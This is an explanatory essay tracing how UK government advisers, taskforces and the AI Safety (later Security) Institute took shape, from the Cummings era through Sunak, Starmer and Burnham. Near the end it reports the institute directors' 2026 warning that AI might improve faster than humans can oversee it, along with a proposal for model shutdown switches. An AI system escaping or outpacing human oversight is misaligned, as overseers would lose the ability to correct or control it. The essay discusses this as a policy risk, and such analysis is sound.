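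| Money for safety | None attached | A share of £100 million | A yearly budget, about $80 million by 2026 |

An institute is harder to abandon than a sentence in a strategy or a prime minister's statement, because it has staff who need work and will protest if a minister tries to close it. Officials can ignore the sentence for years without anyone noticing, and the statement may be forgotten when the prime minister leaves. The institute continued after Sunak lost office in July 2024.

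The £100 million was a bigger commitment than a statement but a smaller one than an institute. It was the starting budget of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new team that would work on the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. In the May statement, Sunak presented the taskforce first as a way to improve public services and second as a way to make AI safer. In October, Phillips wrote that concern over the speed of progress had led to its creation. He may have assumed that the taskforce's later purpose was its original one, or ministers may have found it easier to announce money for better services than money to reduce the risk of extinction.

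### The Blair-Hague report

Phillips returned to the subject in June 2023, co-writing a report with three others for Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. The report was the most public work on AI policy by any of the advisers since leaving office. In their foreword, Blair and Hague called AI so urgent that Britain's response to it mattered more than anything else for the country's future.

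In *A New National Purpose*, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would research safe AI and test systems for dangers. It would also supply the expertise for a British regulator and eventually an international one, because they thought nobody yet knew how to control the most advanced systems and a regulator would have to do research to find out. They wanted the Foundation Model Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister and the AI Council to be dissolved. They also called for much more public computing power, with stricter conditions for its heaviest users, and for a requirement that companies label the synthetic images and video their systems produced.

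Several of these ideas resemble what the advisers had wanted in 2020. Phillips had seen officials delay acting on the case for rapid testing because they could not judge it, and Sentinel would have put people who could judge such a case inside the regulator. A taskforce that answered to the prime minister would have had the protection that Cummings thought any fast-moving team needed.

Five months later, the government created the AI Safety Institute, which was something like half of Sentinel. It tested models and did research, but no regulator depended on it, and it could not stop a company from releasing anything. The report may not have prompted the institute's creation, because when it came out the taskforce already existed, Sunak had met the laboratory heads, and ministers were promising a tougher approach. The report may have given ministers a clearer idea of what to build when they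 had already decided to build something.

Phillips wanted the government to do more than it was ready to do. In the Spectator, in the week before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November, he objected that companies assessed their models only after building them, with testers they chose themselves, and that this did nothing to slow the race between laboratories. He wanted an independent body to audit the next generation of models before release. He also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, switches that could shut a model down, and an international laboratory that would develop AI in place of competing companies. Of the ideas the advisers put forward after leaving government, this laboratory was the closest to the new global institution that Cummings had called for in 2019. Even so, Phillips thought the government had done a "decent job of being ahead of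 the curve" by holding the summit at all.

### Who built the AI Safety Institute

The institute opened on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the taskforce became the permanent institute after four months of building the first team. The institute's connections with the advisers of 2019–2021 are mostly personal and vary a good deal in strength.

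The best known is Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who became ARIA's first chairman in 2022 and still held the post when Sunak chose him to help organise the summit. On 8 November 2023 he gave evidence about the summit to the renamed Science and Technology Committee. Greg Clark still chaired it, and three of the members present, Aaron Bell, Dawn Butler and Katherine Fletcher, had questioned Cummings about ARIA in March 2021.

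The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a critical dossier by a campaign group, treats Clifford's post at ARIA as a link to Cummings, because the agency was Cummings's idea. The link is weak, since Clifford became chair more than a year after Cummings left Number 10. The group made a better point when it asked why a private investor with ties to the founders of DeepMind should help decide how the government oversaw companies like DeepMind. ARIA may have mattered simply because it had given Clifford a senior public post in science, so ministers knew him when they needed somebody for the summit.

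Henry de Zoete had been close to Cummings for much longer. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and then digital director of Vote Leave. He worked closely with Cummings in both jobs, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). He later started a company that switched customers to cheaper energy suppliers. Sunak made him his AI adviser in 2023, and according to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he led the work to set up the institute and the summit.

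De Zoete is therefore the strongest personal link between Cummings and the institute. He also joined the Cabinet Office's board in 2020 as a part-time outside member. But there is no known account of him discussing AGI with Cummings in those years, and his business dealt with household bills. The two former colleagues could easily have become interested in AI separately, particularly after ChatGPT's release.

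Ian Hogarth, an investor, became the taskforce's chairman in June 2023, which put him in charge of British work on AI safety. In his case, the influence had run from Hogarth to Cummings, who had repeated Hogarth's argument about AI and national power in his blog post of March 2019.

Others had less clear links to the earlier advisers. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a leading figure behind the institute and the summit, left in August 2024 after two years in government, so he must have arrived at about the time Phillips was leaving. Sunak's chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had worked in Johnson's Number 10 and for Sunak at the Treasury, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*. He must have known Cummings's team, but that does not show what he thought of AGI.

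### The pandemic as a model

Several of the officials who ran the institute had learned to work quickly during covid. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, had led the Covid Taskforce's strategy team and then run domestic policy in the prime minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*. Nate Burnikell, head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce, had also worked in the Covid Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Both were civil servants. 10DS had helped the Covid Taskforce, among other teams, with its data.

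The form of the new body also came from the pandemic. Phillips wrote that the government had modelled its AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had answered to Johnson. Cummings told Patel that he and others had argued for such a unit in March 2020, when they saw that the normal system was too slow. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) instead credits Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, with leading it. The taskforce model is the clearest thing that the work on AI safety inherited from Number 10 in 2020. Ministers had learned that a small team of outsiders with money and the prime minister's support could achieve in months what a department might not manage in years.

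Phillips pointed out that the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce fails because governments had not agreed that AI was a serious danger, let alone on what would count as having dealt with it. Everyone knew what the Vaccine Taskforce was for, and could count the doses.

### What would have happened without the advisers

Without Cummings and Phillips, ChatGPT would still have come out in November 2022, and the heads of the laboratories would still have had good reasons to visit the prime minister of the country where DeepMind was based. Many of them signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI within a week of the Downing Street meeting. America had no equivalent advisers, yet it announced its own AI safety institute in the same month that Britain opened one. The simplest explanation is that both governments were responding to the same events.

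Sunak's interest explains some of what was particular to Britain, such as the summit. It seems to have been sincere, since it lasted after he left Number 10. PoliticsHome reported that he was then taking free online courses in AI and building a tool to summarise his favourite podcasts, and described AI as the issue he cared about most. Sunak had been chancellor from February 2020, so he worked with Cummings for nine months, but they mostly dealt with the economy and the pandemic. His Treasury also tried to stop ARIA from having its own Act of Parliament.

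Without the advisers, Britain would probably still have had an institute of some kind by the end of 2023. It might have opened later or been smaller, because Sunak would have had fewer people around him who had built a team like this before. The Blair-Hague report might have focused less on superintelligence without Phillips. These effects are modest compared with that of ChatGPT.

### The data science team under Labour

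Cummings believed that his data science team came to a sudden end when Keir Starmer, the new Labour prime minister, took office in July 2024. In a conversation in Oxford that November, published by City Journal, he said that one of the first documents officials gave Starmer to sign ordered "the destruction of this team". According to Cummings, the Cabinet Office was dismantling the team, and its members had been told they were not welcome. He thought officials disliked the team because it gave the prime minister better information than they had, which threatened their power.

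The official record does not show that the interest faded, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the UK Parliament's *10 Downing Street* (2024), Georgia Gould, a Cabinet Office minister, told a Conservative MP who had asked about the team's size that it had the equivalent of 21 full-time staff on 31 July 2024, out of 25 posts, and a budget of £2.347 million for the year. That is about £94,000 per post, enough to fill them all. But the financial year had begun in April, when Sunak was still prime minister, and staff given notice in early July might well have still been working there at the end of the month.

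Gould's second answer to the UK Parliament, on 11 September, is slightly more informative. She described 10DS as a working team that built predictive models, advised on evidence and tracked whether the government was meeting its priorities, and she mentioned no plan to close it. A minister who knew of such a plan could have left it out, but would have risked misleading Parliament by implying that the team had a future.

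Later events suggest that the interest largely survived the advisers' departure. Rachel Sylvester reported that Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's chief of staff, had held a competition to find talented people with ideas about AI. Only 10 of the 1,500 officials who entered passed the maths test. Number 10 invited them to a contest in Downing Street, and the best were to join 20 "innovation fellows", mostly from outside government, in 10DS. The 20 fellows would nearly have doubled the size of 10DS, which Cummings had described as being destroyed.

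Cummings later gave a different account. In his 2025 Oxford lecture, *What needs to change about the British government*, he said that the Cabinet Office and the Treasury had "tried to vandalize" 10DS "for five years and close it down". If they were still trying after five years, they had not succeeded in July 2024. He may have heard about a real proposal that ministers dropped, or about real departures, or he may have confused 10DS with another team. In July 2024 the government moved the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a newer group that built AI tools for public services, from the Cabinet Office to the science department (Hansard, 2024). A hostile observer could have described that as pushing AI experts away from the centre of government. The document Cummings said Starmer had signed has not become public.

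The survival of 10DS is weak evidence that interest in AGI lasted. According to Gould, the team was giving ministers better numbers in 2024, as Ben Warner had designed it to do in 2020. The government's work on the dangers of advanced AI took place at the AI Safety Institute, which had a budget more than twenty times as large.

### From Starmer to Burnham

Starmer kept the institute and gave it more money. The Spectator Australia's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) listed AI among the few areas where his government had done well. In 2025 his ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, a sign that they wanted it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. Clifford became Starmer's AI adviser and left at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

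Jade Leung replaced him on 15 August 2025. She remained the institute's chief technology officer and spent part of her week in Number 10. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), her task was to help Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects. She reported directly to Starmer and the science secretary.

Leung had been head of governance at OpenAI. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she had earlier helped to found GovAI, the centre for AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was an author of work on testing AI models for extreme risks. One of the contributors to *Future Proof*, the most likely source of much of what the 2021 strategy contained about AGI, had also worked at GovAI. These researchers were outsiders sending proposals to the government in 2021, and four years later one of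 them, Leung, was advising the prime minister. Their path into Number 10 is much easier to trace than any influence from Cummings's team, and it did not depend on who had been special adviser in 2020.

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and reorganised the centre of government within days. He set up an AI Taskforce under Vallance, broke up the science department, and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI Taskforce* reported complaints that the government's digital staff now belonged to their third department in three years. The Cabinet Office again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as the model and claimed that AI would be at the very centre of government "for the first time", although Warner's data scientists had sat about 30 metres from Johnson. Ilott took charge of the new taskforce in August,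 according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and de Zoete became a director of the institute he had helped to create.

Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office said in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would continue to advise the taskforce on security and that the prime minister would appoint a new AI adviser in due course.

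In July the taskforce's stated aims had been growth and better public services, but by November Burnham was talking about losing control of AI. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was near a dangerous tipping point, and cited a letter he had just received from the institute's two directors. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI might improve faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought AI that improves itself without human help had come much closer in recent months. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly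 the subject had grown in importance since he took office.

On official advice, a prime minister was now making much the same argument that Cummings had made on his blog in March 2019. De Zoete, who signed the letter, was Cummings's old colleague, but he wrote as head of an institute that had spent three years testing AI models. He had far better evidence than a blogger could have had in 2019.

Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. Cummings called for a new global institution but never resolved how to persuade the countries that are ahead in AI to take part, and Burnham faces the same difficulty. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that America already had one.
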